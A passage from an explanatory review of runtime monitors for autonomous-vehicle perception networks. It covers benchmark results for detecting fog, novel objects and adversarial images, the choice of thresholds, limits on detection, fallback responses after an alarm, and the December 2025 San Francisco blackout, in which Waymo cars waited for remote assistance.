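Most of these scores are effectively no better than guessing. ALOOC did better than guessing in snow but worse in fog, so a team that had tested it only in snow would have badly overestimated it. Across all the test sets, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the three monitors.

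The paper also gives false alarm and miss rates, but the two may have been swapped in some tests. For ODIN on everyday photographs, the published miss rate is 81% for rotated, snowy and foggy images alike, while the false alarm rate varies from 8% to 32%. The familiar images were apparently the same each time, so the false alarm rate should have stayed constant, not the miss rate. A swap would not change the MCC.

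The monitors also worsened results on ordinary images. The classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96 on familiar German signs, but this fell to between 0.50 and 0.64 when alarms could cancel its answers, because so many alarms cancelled correct ones.

### Thresholds for threats nobody has seen

Later tests used deeper networks and better scores, but even a good score needs a threshold. AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show how well a monitor works at the single threshold a vehicle has to use.

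In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much it helps to know the threat in advance. They exposed each of 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor to nine threats: three sets of novel classes, three kinds of shift and three attacks. For each threat, they chose the monitor's threshold in four ways, using familiar images alone, familiar images plus examples of that threat, familiar images plus examples of the other eight, or familiar images plus examples of all nine.

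The monitors did best when the researchers had examples of the threat itself. Without such examples, familiar images alone worked at least as well as familiar images plus the other eight threats. Those threats ranged from obvious changes that the network handled correctly to invisible ones that fooled it, so they were a poor guide for setting the threshold.

A monitor's performance also depends on the rule used to choose its threshold. A common rule maximises F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 trials, this rule produced a monitor that rejected every image. Dang and colleagues had more success maximising the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers accepted. This mean is zero for a monitor that rejects every image.

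These results cast doubt on many published figures. Engineers install monitors largely to catch what they did not foresee, but researchers often tune a monitor on examples of the same threat they then test it against.

### Fog, rain, blur and noise

*Monitoring Perception Reliability in Autonomous Driving* (Hell and colleagues, 2021) is an early comparison of monitors in bad weather. According to Schotschneider and colleagues, it covers fog and rain in the CARLA driving simulator and in DrivingStereo, a set of road recordings, using a network that estimates depth. It compares a variational autoencoder, a self-supervised method and likelihood regret, which measures how much better a generative model could describe an image if engineers tuned it to that image alone. Likelihood regret helps with smooth images, to which the model can assign a high density just because they are simple. Keser and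 colleagues report that likelihood regret and the self-supervised method both outperformed the autoencoder.

Much of the evidence on shift comes from artificial changes. Ferreira and colleagues' 2024 survey found that most papers perturb test images or change the weather in a simulator. This lets researchers control severity exactly. Severity has a large effect, as Keser and colleagues' results for thin and dense fog showed.

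Detecting fog is also different from detecting an error caused by fog. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, using a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. Their input monitor checks only four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It raises an alarm if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. Their internal monitor checks whether the features of each detected runway fall within the ranges recorded for correct detections.

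The researchers tested both monitors on 2,212 synthetic images, first unaltered and then with five kinds of corruption at three strengths. They counted the network as wrong if it missed the runway, reported a false one or outlined it too inaccurately. The rates below are derived from their published results.

| Images | Network wrong | Input monitor: errors flagged | Input monitor: correct results flagged | Internal monitor: errors flagged | Internal monitor: correct results flagged |
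|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Light blur | 25% | 30% | 35% | 22% | 11% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% | almost 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

The input monitor detected heavy fog and noise very well. But in every row it flagged correct results about as often as errors, so its alarms were almost no help in judging whether the network had found the runway. In heavy fog the network was still right 71% of the time, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those correct results.

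The internal monitor was more selective on unaltered images and in fog, though it caught few errors. In heavy noise it flagged a far larger share of correct results than of errors. This may be because it checks only runways that the network has detected, so it cannot flag an error if noise makes the network miss the runway altogether.

Dario and colleagues also checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within its operational design domain. On unaltered images, the three monitors together caught 48% of errors and rejected 39% of correct results. The researchers conclude that monitors still reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems. Road scenes have far more kinds of objects and backgrounds than runway approaches, so four simple image properties would probably be even less informative in a car.

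### Novel classes and rare variants

Detection of novel classes depends heavily on the monitor. On real road hazards, the energy score and Keser and colleagues' best monitor performed very differently. In the 2021 benchmark, none of the three monitors was good at telling German traffic signs from everyday objects such as dogs and lorries, so a large difference in content does not guarantee detection.

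Rare variants of known objects are harder to test. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers building a novel-class test usually count the test images that come with the training dataset as familiar and take the unfamiliar ones from a dataset with different classes. In such a test, a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat would count as familiar because "pedestrian" is a known class. If the monitor flagged her, the researchers would record a false alarm, even if the network had mistaken her for a road sign. High scores therefore don't show that a monitor can detect rare variants, and tuning a monitor on these tests may teach it to accept such variants.

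A monitor can also learn from its training data to accept unusual objects. One network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When they plotted the network's features, the correctly classified images formed compact clusters, and many of the misclassified ones lay well outside them. Outside-the-Box normally stretches its ranges to include every training image, so it would later accept images similar to the misclassified ones as safe.

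Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%. The improvement was small but consistent across 54 tests, and leaving the images out takes almost no extra work. Some of the misclassified images may have been rare variants, but the experiment did not examine them separately.

### Detection rates for attacks

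Detection rates for attacks depend on the type and size of the change. Against FGSM, the three monitors from 2021 had MCC scores between −0.23 and 0.19 across the two training datasets. The edge comparison by Klingner and colleagues did much better against strong PGD attacks, flagging at least 96% at strength 16 but only 31% at strength 4 on KITTI. Cai and Koutsoukos's monitors flagged every simulated attack with painted road lines, but without a false alarm rate for that test, the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems.

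Xu and Li reviewed 74 studies of attacks and detectors but did not calculate an overall detection rate, because the studies differed too much in their sensors, attacks and thresholds. They warn that some detectors do much worse against attackers who know about them.

### A survey's map of monitors and safety concerns

Schotschneider and colleagues compared monitor types across causes by summarising the literature. Their survey gives each type of monitor one to three ticks for each safety concern.

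| What the monitor observes | Generalization errors | OOD errors | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Internal representations | ✓✓ | ✓✓✓ | ✓✓ |
| Outputs | ✓ | ✓✓ | ✓ |

This is not a head-to-head test, and the survey does not define the ticks. They may partly reflect how much researchers have published on each combination. Of the 16 methods the survey lists, ten target unfamiliar inputs and four target attacks.

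The ticks don't reliably predict the results of individual tests. Internal monitors have the most ticks for OOD errors, but in the runway test the input monitor caught 96% of the errors in heavy fog and the internal monitor caught 27%. According to the survey's discussion, input monitors work for obvious anomalies but have difficulty with rare environmental conditions, internal monitors often need a lot of computing power, and output monitors are limited because networks can be confident when they are wrong. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor can cover all the risks.

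### Whether to score unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers

In the runway test, the input monitor looks excellent if its job is to detect fog and poor if its job is to detect errors. Researchers disagree about which job to score. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor exists to stop wrong predictions, so researchers should judge it on those. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right:

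$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct one. A perfect monitor would accept every input in $D_f$ and reject all others, even those that look familiar.

Scoring a monitor on whether it detects unfamiliar inputs can give different results from scoring it on whether it catches the network's errors. The network is sometimes right about an unfamiliar input. In one of Guérin and colleagues' examples, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80% when they brightened its test images slightly, and to 38% when they brightened them much more. If all the slightly brightened images count as unfamiliar, a perfect OOD detector rejects four correct answers for every error it catches. The network can also be wrong about a familiar input, and a perfect OOD detector accepts that error.

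To see how often this happens, the researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector using the known labels of their test sets. They tested 27 sets of unfamiliar images, each with two networks. Even for novel classes, where the network is always wrong on unfamiliar images, this ideal detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most tests, all of them on familiar images. It did worse for shifts and attacks.

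Which monitor looks best also depends on the score used. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors on the same tests. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of the network's errors, but it had no clear lead in detecting unfamiliar images.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, found a similar effect with two monitors and images of altered brightness. One monitor used features from the classifier, and the other used features from a separate autoencoder. On detecting the altered images, the autoencoder monitor was far ahead. On detecting errors, the comparison was less clear:

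| | Autoencoder features | Classifier features |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 57% | 23% |
| Correct answers flagged | 45% | 23% |

The autoencoder monitor caught more errors than the classifier monitor but rejected almost twice as many correct answers. The classifier monitor would keep the system available more often, but it flagged errors and correct answers at the same rate, so it did no better than flagging 23% of images at random.

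Not every error leads to an accident. The same researchers simulated a car whose emergency brakes relied on a pedestrian detector. They repeated a scene in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars 53 times, with smoke, glare, noise and other disturbances. The monitor checked image contrast and flagged detections that appeared too suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car.

| Measure | Hazard removed | Hazard remaining | Cost |
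|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, as a share of frames | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% of frames wrongly flagged |
| Accidents, as a share of runs | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80% less driving |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors in individual frames with a small false alarm rate, but it prevented only half the accidents and kept the car stopped most of the time. Even a small false alarm rate adds up quickly when one alarm ends the drive. If 6.5% of frames caused false alarms independently, the car would have only a 26% chance of getting through 20 frames without one. The accident figures are rough because they come from only about eight crashes, of which the monitor prevented about four.

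Scoring wrong answers treats all errors alike unless researchers add weights, although misreading a 30 limit as 20 is much less dangerous than misreading a stop sign as a 30 limit. The result also applies only to the network tested, so engineers have to repeat the test after retraining. And they can count errors only on labelled images, which may not include conditions they failed to foresee.

A network can also give a correct answer by luck. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a criterion that would reject such answers. An input is within the network's scope only if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features on which its answers normally depend. If those features are absent, the system should discard the answer even if it is correct. To apply this criterion, engineers must first identify the right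 features.

Much of the case for judging monitors by the errors they catch comes from one group in Toulouse, whose members wrote the 2021 benchmark, the threshold study and the runway test. The group's latest work, by Dario and colleagues, gives unfamiliarity a larger role. It recommends removing clearly unfamiliar images first and then using an internal monitor on the rest, because the internal monitor they tested was weak on corrupted images. They still measure the result by the errors caught and the correct answers lost.

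### Limits on what any monitor can detect

Some errors would remain even with an ideal monitor. Suppose familiar images have the distribution $p(x)$ and images from some unfamiliar source have the distribution $q(x)$. For each possible image, the monitor must either flag it, which adds $p(x)$ to the false alarm rate, or accept it, which adds $q(x)$ to the miss rate. The best it can do is choose the smaller cost every time, so

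$$\text{false alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} \ge \int \min(p(x), q(x))\,dx$$

The right-hand side is the overlap between the two distributions. The same rule applies to a monitor's scores. In the earlier example with bell-shaped scores, images with a stroller scored one standard deviation higher on average than familiar images. The overlap is then 62%, so no threshold on that score can bring the sum of the two error rates below 62%. The foggy images scored three standard deviations higher than familiar images on average, which lowers the minimum to 13%. A better score might separate the stroller images more clearly, but no score can separate images that both sources produce equally often.

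Engineers also don't know $q$ in advance. Every useful monitor accepts most familiar images, so it would completely miss an unfamiliar source that produced only such images. A miss rate is therefore meaningful only for a stated kind of unfamiliar input.

Guérin and colleagues also raise a problem with the term "familiar". They cite earlier work showing that a new image is almost never a weighted average of training images, because images have so many dimensions. In this sense, the network must extrapolate even on ordinary test images, and only the training images are unambiguously familiar.

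*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitors using the uncertainty or features of a network trained on familiar data confuse being uncertain, or being far away in feature space, with being OOD. The network is uncertain about the distant grey smudge from the earlier example, but the smudge is not necessarily OOD. An electric scooter rider, meanwhile, can be OOD but close to pedestrians in feature space. According to Li and colleagues, the resulting errors persist despite larger models, more data, combined scores, better estimates of epistemic uncertainty and training on sample outliers. They add that generative models have their own fundamental limitations.

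One possible reply is that if engineers want to catch wrong answers, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, an alarm about an ambiguous smudge is useful whether or not the smudge is OOD. Dario and colleagues accordingly reserve the term "OOD monitor" for monitors that examine only the input, and class those that use a network's features or outputs as error monitors. These definitions settle what to call the smudge alarm but don't help detect the scooter, which the network may misclassify with high confidence while producing ordinary features.

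Another reply is that a method with errors nobody can eliminate can still be useful if those errors are rare in the conditions that matter. Keser and colleagues detected many novel objects and severe shifts by using features from large pretrained models instead of the perception network. However, their results for thin fog suggest that such errors aren't always rare.

### Whether a monitor can name the cause

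A monitor can sometimes identify which condition has changed. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE* (2022) describes an autoencoder that compresses each image from a simulated car into 30 numbers. The researchers chose five numbers that varied strongly with rain or brightness and used them for a general alarm. They also used one of the five as an indicator for rain and another as an indicator for brightness.

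| Change in the scene | General alarm | Rain indicator | Brightness indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Heavier rain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Higher brightness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New road | Yes | No | No |

All five results are correct. For the new road, the monitor in effect detected a change other than rain or brightness. But each row covers a single 20-second scene, and the same five numbers responded most strongly to both rain and brightness. The researchers' measure of how well the numbers separated the two conditions was only 0.0018, on a scale where 1 is complete separation. The indicators might therefore confuse the two conditions in more varied scenes, and real weather usually changes several things at once.

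*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that learns which recorded conditions, such as weather, time of day, blur and contrast, tend to accompany a detector's mistakes. It can then explain an alarm in words that an engineer understands. But one of the mistakes the monitor was trained on occurred on a motorway in clear daylight, in an image that was neither blurred nor low in contrast. These conditions don't obviously explain the mistake, which could have come from a gap in the detector's training data.

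Telling an attack from an accident is harder. Xu and Li conclude that a suspicion score alone usually cannot show whether an input comes from natural drift, a gap in the training data, a faulty sensor or an attacker. For example, the edge comparison raises alarms for random noise, which can occur without an attack.

Attacks are also hard to recognise because they are rare. Suppose a monitor flags every attacked image and 5% of all others. If one image in a million is attacked, only about one alarm in 50,000 is due to an attack. To recognise an attack, engineers need evidence from outside the image, such as repeated alarms at the same junction.

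### The evidence by cause and monitor type

In the table below, "strong" means that monitors of this type caught most cases with few false alarms in at least one test. "Weak" means the results were poor or mixed, or the test lacked a false alarm rate. "Missing" means none of the tests described so far gives a detection rate, although other studies may. Input monitors include those that use large pretrained models. Consistency checks compare sensors, successive frames or different outputs, and error predictors learn from a detector's past mistakes.

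| Cause | Input monitors | Internal and output monitors | Consistency checks | Error predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distributional shift** | | | | |
| Heavy fog, rain or noise | Strong | Weak | Missing | Weak |
| Thin fog | Weak | Weak | Missing | Missing |
| New roads or a new country | Strong | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Misaligned sensor | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| **Insufficient training data** | | | | |
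| Novel class | Strong with large pretrained models, otherwise weak | Weak | Missing | Missing |
| Rare variant of a known object | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| **Cyber-attack** | | | | |
| Calculated pixel changes | Weak | Weak | Strong for large changes, weak for small ones | Missing |
| Lines painted on the road | Weak | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Sensor spoofing or replay | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
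| Backdoor in the training data | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| **Any cause** | | | | |
| Mistake on an ordinary-looking input | Weak | Weak | Missing | Strong on everyday photographs, weak on lidar |

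## What the vehicle can do after an alarm

An alarm improves safety only if the vehicle has a fallback, meaning a response that is safer than continuing to drive as before. In most of the studies that Ferreira and colleagues surveyed, the monitor only raises an alarm, and the researchers don't investigate what the vehicle should do next.

### What each fallback needs

The table assumes a car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at a moderate 3.5 metres per second squared.

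| Fallback | Time needed | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | Starts within a fraction of a second | Brakes, and following drivers who react |
| Using another sensor | A few frames | A sensor free of the same problem, and software that can drive with it |
| Stopping in the lane | About 4 seconds and 28 metres | Brakes and steering |
| Pulling over | As long as it takes to reach a safe space | Brakes, steering and enough perception to find the space |
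| Asking a remote person | Seconds, or minutes if there is a queue | Cameras, a data link and a qualified person who is free |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing down shortens it more than proportionally. Firm braking at 7 metres per second squared stops the vehicle in 14 metres from 50 km/h but in only 5 metres from 30 km/h.

In the most common design in the research, a simpler program that doesn't use the suspect network takes control. This is hard in a car. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a plain laser rangefinder can't tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and that a car which stopped for everything the laser detected would hardly be usable. Designers therefore tend to fall back on a human driver or emergency braking. A human driver may take over too late, and emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway.

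The fallback also needs a working computer. Iqbal and colleagues describe designs that keep the stopping software on a separate microcontroller, so it still runs if the main perception software stalls.

### Asking a remote person

Remote assistants mostly give advice and leave the driving to the vehicle. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that if nobody answers a request, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's reply, published with Aurora's, describes an exception in which its staff can, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

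Remote assistants take much longer to respond than the data link takes to carry a message. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. Waymo told Markey that advice arrives "a matter of seconds" after a request; in five seconds, the same car would travel 69 metres. Remote help therefore suits a car that has stopped or can safely wait, and Waymo doesn't intend it for avoiding collisions.

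Advice from remote assistants can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. All seven companies the office questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. None would disclose how often its vehicles request remote assistance.

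### How many alarms are false

A monitor that checks 10 frames a second checks 36,000 an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1% gives 360 false alarms an hour. Most alarms will be false if unfamiliar frames are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of frames that are truly unfamiliar, $d$ the share of those that the monitor catches and $f$ the false alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is right is

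$$P = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar frames but also 5% of ordinary ones. In a million frames, it would flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 49,995 ordinary ones, so only about 0.2% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

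Whether the car should act on such a weak alarm depends on the cost of each mistake. Stopping is worthwhile if

$$P \times C_{\text{ignore}} > (1-P) \times C_{\text{stop}}$$

where $C_{\text{ignore}}$ is the expected harm from ignoring a correct alarm and $C_{\text{stop}}$ is the cost of a needless stop, which includes the risk that somebody drives into the back of the car. With the numbers above, ignoring a correct alarm would have to be about 530 times as costly as a needless stop. Easing off the accelerator costs much less, so it can be worth doing on much weaker evidence. This is an argument for a graded response, in which the car slows a little at first and stops only if the evidence builds up.

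### Waiting for more evidence

The car can gather more evidence by waiting. Suppose it responds only when the monitor has flagged at least 8 of the last 10 frames. If errors in different frames were independent, this rule would catch 99% of unfamiliar scenes that last a second, and false alarms would practically disappear. But successive frames are nearly identical, so their errors are not independent. If all ten frames in each second always gave the same result, the monitor would still raise a false alarm in 5% of seconds, or 180 an hour. Engineers have to measure where a real monitor falls between these two extremes.

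The rule takes at least 0.8 seconds to respond, which is similar to the delays of Cai and Koutsoukos's monitors in heavy rain. A car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres in that time and needs another 14 to stop with firm braking. If a pedestrian is 25 metres away when the first strange frame arrives, the car has no margin. A short attack could also end before the rule responds. In Zhang and colleagues' test, half a second of switching labels was enough to make the tracking software drop a nearby vehicle.

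The car can also reduce false alarms by ignoring those that don't affect its driving. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that a monitor should predict whether the whole decision-making system will perform poorly. An unfamiliar object on a balcony matters less than one in the lane. If 19 in 20 false alarms came from things outside the car's path, ignoring them would cut the 1,800 false alarms an hour in the example to 90. But the car may be wrong about what is in its path. Until shortly before the crash in Tempe, Uber's software predicted that the woman with the bicycle would stay out of the car's lane.

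### Matching the response to the cause

A monitor can seldom identify the cause of an alarm, so the vehicle's first response has to be reasonably safe whatever the cause. Slowing down usually meets that requirement. The cause matters more for decisions about the rest of the trip and for later training.

Distributional shift often affects every frame until conditions change, so the vehicle's best response may be to leave the area. Waymo took this approach with a whole fleet in November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company tracked an approaching storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service. But Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still on the road caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets.

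If a camera has slipped on its mounting, the car has to recalibrate the camera or stop relying on it, since leaving the area won't help. If the car can identify what is wrong with an image, software can sometimes correct it. Ferreira and colleagues list filters that remove haze or water drops and others that fill in damaged pixels.

The car can respond to a gap in the training data by keeping its distance and recording the case. Engineers can then label the recording and retrain the network, since repairs and a backup camera won't help. Retraining can make the network worse at cases it used to handle, so engineers also have to retest it on old cases. Until the update arrives, every car with the same software has the same gap. In July 2026, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled all its vehicles after one apparently drove into a fire scene obscured by smoke (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous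 Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke*).

After a suspected attack, the car should give less weight to the affected sensor, even when its data look plausible. Engineers should keep the recording out of the training set until somebody has checked it. Ferreira and colleagues expect retraining on flagged frames to improve safety in the long run, but that depends on correct labels, and they note that companies sometimes produce labels with other networks. If a patch on a stop sign causes both the car's network and the labelling network to classify it as a speed limit sign, retraining would reinforce the error. An attacker could also set off alarms on purpose to get doctored images into the training data.

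### Planning while the networks disagree

The car doesn't have to choose between ignoring an alarm and stopping. An early alternative came from Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* They trained an ensemble of networks to imitate an expert driver. Each network $k$ gives a possible path $y$ a score, $\log q_k(y|x)$, which is higher if the expert would be more likely to take that path in scene $x$. The cautious version of their planner chooses the path with the best worst score:

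$$y^* = \arg\max_y \min_k \log q_k(y|x)$$

The table gives invented scores for a car that meets its first roundabout.

| Path | Network A | Network B | Network C | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the island | −1 | −8 | −7 | −5.3 | −8 |
| The wrong way round | −9 | −1 | −6 | −5.3 | −9 |
| Slowly round the right way | −3 | −3 | −2 | −2.7 | −3 |

Network A alone would send the car across the island, and network B alone would send it into oncoming traffic. Neither network assigns the third path its highest likelihood, but no network assigns it a very low one, so it ranks first whether the paths are compared by average or worst score.

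Filos and colleagues trained the planners in one simulated town and tested them on kinds of road that the town didn't have. The table shows how often each planner reached its destination without breaking a rule or crashing, in 40 to 70 trials per kind of road.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
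| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 97.5% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 87.5% | 42% |

The "best score" planner uses an ensemble without the caution and does no better overall than one network, so the ensemble alone does not explain the improvement. Caution clearly helped, but even the most successful planner failed at more than half the roundabouts. It can only choose among paths that the networks can score, and the networks may all be wrong in the same way.

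The researchers also used the variance of the networks' scores as an alarm. In 50 crash scenes for each method, they found that the variance four seconds before the crash was a useful warning, but the single network's own score was not. In a second version of the system, when the variance was high, the car requested instructions from an expert, followed them and immediately updated its networks. The success rate on the hardest roads rose as the expert gave more instructions. But the expert was the simulator's autopilot, so the test did not include the delay of waiting for a person to respond. The method also needed many demonstrations, the networks could lose what they had learned earlier, and updating them immediately would leave no time to check for an attack.

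### Recovery paths prepared in advance

Large vision-language models could help to choose a fallback, but they can take several seconds to answer. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, get round this by asking the questions before anything goes wrong. Their system, FORTRESS, works in stages:

1. During normal operation, a vision-language model looks for places that match a description such as "vacant road shoulders", and the system stores their coordinates.
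2. A language model lists general kinds of danger, such as being near a person or high temperature.
3. A smaller, faster model turns descriptions of places into lists of numbers. The system measures how close each description is to each danger, and sets its limits using descriptions of places known to be safe.
4. When a monitor raises an alarm, a planner searches for a path to a stored place that avoids obstacles and anything too close to a listed danger.

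The third stage can distinguish a ladder from a person standing on one, a combination that may be dangerous even though neither "person" nor "ladder" is dangerous alone. Ganai and colleagues tested how well this stage separates safe descriptions from unsafe ones. They averaged its accuracy on the two groups, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Method | Invented road scenes | Real data from a walking robot |
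|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS, best of three fast models | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| FORTRESS, worst of three fast models | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Asking o3-mini on the spot | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Asking o4-mini on the spot | 0.86 | 0.85 |

FORTRESS did slightly better than querying a slow model, but only with the right fast model, which differed between datasets. The slow models date from 2025, so newer ones may be more accurate. The main advantage of FORTRESS is speed. The physical tests used a walking robot and a drone, so they give little evidence about how it would perform on a car in traffic. FORTRESS also relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm, and if the monitor fails to do so, the vehicle doesn't use the prepared path.

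Hodge and colleagues describe AESOP, which compares the current situation with past experience and uses a language model to choose a fallback. They also describe a related system, by Musau and colleagues, that calculates which states a vehicle could reach in the next few moments and hands control to a safety program if any is dangerous.

### When a whole fleet asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. A dark signal was a known input for Waymo's software, which treats it as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant and waited for the answer before going.

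In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that the first traffic signals failed around noon but caused no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Enough remote assistants to handle unrelated requests may be too few when one event prompts many cars to ask for help at once. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles. If each car asked for help once an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, the 50 requests a minute would keep roughly 25 assistants busy. If 300 cars then asked at the same moment, all 70 assistants would need about two and a half minutes to answer them, even with no other work. Those cars might ask again at the next dark signal.

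SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo reported in its filing that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, so SFCTA probably counted stops rather than cars. Not all the stops were at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, somebody had to fetch the car, which is consistent with the 63 retrievals that SFCTA reported.

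Even so, the few cars in the wrong place did harm. SFCTA reports that at least three obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that at least one call involved a 53-minute wait. The cars also blocked one another. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

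Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The evidence mostly supports him, since the cars recognised the dark signals and had a rule for them. But the cars were designed to wait for confirmation. Waymo had introduced this precaution when its fleet was smaller, and it worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes are specific to power cuts. An earthquake could fill the streets with rubble and damage the mobile network at the same time, so that cars would need more help but be unable to request it.
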